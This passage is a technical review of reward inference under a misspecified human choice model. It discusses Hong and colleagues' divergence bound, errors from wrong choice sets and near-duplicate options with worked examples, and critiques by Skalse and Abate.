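The bracketed expression is the part of the model error that the learner removes by changing the reward. K(θ̃) is never negative, so leaving it out gives Hong and colleagues' bound. They also require the person's real behaviour to be log-concave, which this argument does not need. In their printed proof, they drop an average that can be negative, because it compares probabilities at θ̃ over choices made at θ*. They justify dropping it by calling it a divergence.

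### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and 10 people

Hong and colleagues tested how error in the choice model relates to error in the inferred reward, using three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 3, which the learner had to infer from among 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. A nearer square gave a reward of 1, and the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, a small divergence between the learner's choice model and the person's behavior went with a small error in the inferred reward.

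They also derive bounds on the divergence for these biases, but the bounds are very loose. With five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound for a person who misjudges the 30% chance by one percentage point is about 1,500. The experiments are therefore better evidence than these bounds that such biases do little harm.

In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad, the learner inferred the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push, or had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues also recorded games by 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they did not allow properly for gravity. The learner modeled the player as a mixture of this policy and a nearly optimal one, and the inferred position became more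 accurate as the human policy's share grew.

That trend is encouraging, but the human policy was also the true behaviour, so the mixture had to end at the correct model. Each test also had only one unknown number, and none varied the choice set or the number of near-duplicates.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated larger errors and found that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can be worse than keeping the prior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the noisily rational model.

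### The divergence from a wrong choice set

Hong and colleagues do not apply their bound to either error, but the divergence has a simple form for both. The formulas and worked figures below follow from the definitions and do not come from their paper.

Suppose a person follows the Boltzmann model, and the learner's set contains everything she considered and some other options. Her possible choices have the same numerators in both models, so only the normalisers differ:

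divergence = log(Z_assumed / Z_true), with both normalisers computed at θ*.

The divergence equals −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model gives to options she never considered. It is 0.05 if q is 5% and 3.0 if q is 95%. If the model adds m options no better than her best one, the divergence is at most log(1 + m). If an added option can be much better than everything she considered, even one can make the divergence arbitrarily large. This fits the large gridworld losses from choice sets that contained something better than she had considered.

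In the example of the drivers who knew only a 10 km and an 11 km route, the true penalty was 1 per kilometre, but a learner that assumed they also knew 20 routes of 13 km inferred 1.94. The divergence at the true penalty is 0.55, and c is 0.49 for penalties between 1 and 1.94, so the bound on the squared error is 2.2. The actual squared error is 0.88. Raising the penalty to 1.94 reduces the divergence to 0.12, so the inferred reward compensates for about three quarters of the model error.

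If the assumed set omits something the person sometimes chooses, the model gives that choice a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative. The reward may still be recoverable, because a Boltzmann learner whose set lies inside the true one can discard the choices from outside it, as with the drivers' routes. The divergence on the remaining choices is zero. If the assumed set instead includes options the person does not have, the divergence is finite for finite β, but discarding choices does not remove it.

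### The divergence from near-duplicates

Now suppose that people choose among clusters of identical options and then pick a member at random, while the learner's Boltzmann model counts every member. If n is the size of the chosen cluster,

divergence = log E[n] − E[log n],

where E is the average over people's choices. To derive this, note that the model multiplies the weight of each cluster by n, which multiplies the normaliser by E[n]. A chosen option's real probability divided by its modelled probability is therefore E[n] / n. Taking the logarithm and averaging gives the formula. The divergence is zero if every cluster that people choose has the same size.

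In this example, one route goes left and three identical routes go right, all four are equally good, and people go each way half the time. E[n] is 2, so the divergence is log 2 − ½ log 3, or 0.144. The learner infers that the left route is better by log 3, or 1.10, when the true difference is 0, so the squared error is 1.21. Between 0 and log 3, the curvature is smallest at 0, where the model gives the left route a probability of 1/4, so c is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The bound on the squared error is therefore 2 × 0.144 / 0.1875, or 1.53.

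This is close to the actual error, but the bound gets looser with more duplicates, because they also reduce c. With 100 routes on the right, the squared error is 21 and the bound is 330.

### Why a larger divergence can do less harm

A large divergence in the choice model can leave the inferred reward unchanged, because extra options matter only if their total probability differs between candidate rewards. For example, if the learner's set contains three copies of every option the person saw, the extra copies have the same total probability under every candidate reward.

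The table compares this case with two others. People go left and right equally often in all three, and the true difference in reward is 0.

| What people considered | What the learner assumes | Divergence at the true reward | Divergence after fitting | Inferred advantage of the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left route and three right routes, which they treat as one | Four separate routes | 0.144 | 0 | 1.10 |
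| One left route and one right route | One left route and three right routes | 0.693 | 0.549 | 1.10 |
| One left route and one right route | Three left routes and three right routes | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

The last row has the largest divergence and no reward error. The first two rows have very different divergences but the same reward error, because only the part of the divergence that fitting removes affects the reward, and that part is 0.144 in both.

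Hong and colleagues write that, under their assumptions, refining the model will monotonically improve the reward. The last two rows are a counterexample. If the learner in the last row correctly deletes the two extra left routes, the divergence falls from 1.099 to 0.693, which lowers the limit on the reward error, but the error itself rises from 0 to 1.10.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to simulated paired comparisons. It then altered the simulated preferences so that no reward could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting reward the same. With more data, the learner approached that reward for both the original and the altered preferences, but its predictions stayed less accurate for the altered ones.

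In other cases, the model error changes the reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters with limited attention and finds that the fitted reward depends on which pairs the dataset contains and how often. It gives a three-item example where this dependence reverses a preference. The part of the raters' choices that forms a cycle has no effect on the reward, because no reward can represent a cycle.

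### A small distance between opposite preferences

Even a small squared error can reverse a preference. If people prefer the right-hand routes by 0.1, the learner in the table's first row infers that the left-hand routes are better by 1.0. If people prefer the left by 2, it infers a preference of 3.1 for the left and still recommends the correct side. The squared error is 1.21 in both cases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to squared distance for this reason. They instead measure how differently two rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. They prove that, under this measure, no continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small reward error when behaviour differs slightly from the model. A very weak preference and its opposite both produce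 nearly random choices, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Excluding rewards with small numerical values does not help, because a reward can have large values and still hardly distinguish between policies.

Skalse and Abate's scale treats a reversed preference as equally serious whether the person cares a great deal or hardly at all, though in the second case she loses little by her own standards. Squared distance, by contrast, can penalize a wrong β even when the inferred ranking is correct. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this error merely rescales the reward. If the true difference between two options is 3 and the learner assumes half the correct β, it infers a difference of 6. The squared error is 9, but Skalse and Abate count the error as zero because the ranking is correct.

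They also criticise the assumption that a single reward fits the data best. In one of their examples, an agent on a slippery grid behaves the same way under two rewards that would call for opposite behaviour on a grid where it never slips. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that, under the standard models, such ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned, but may not be harmless in a new one.
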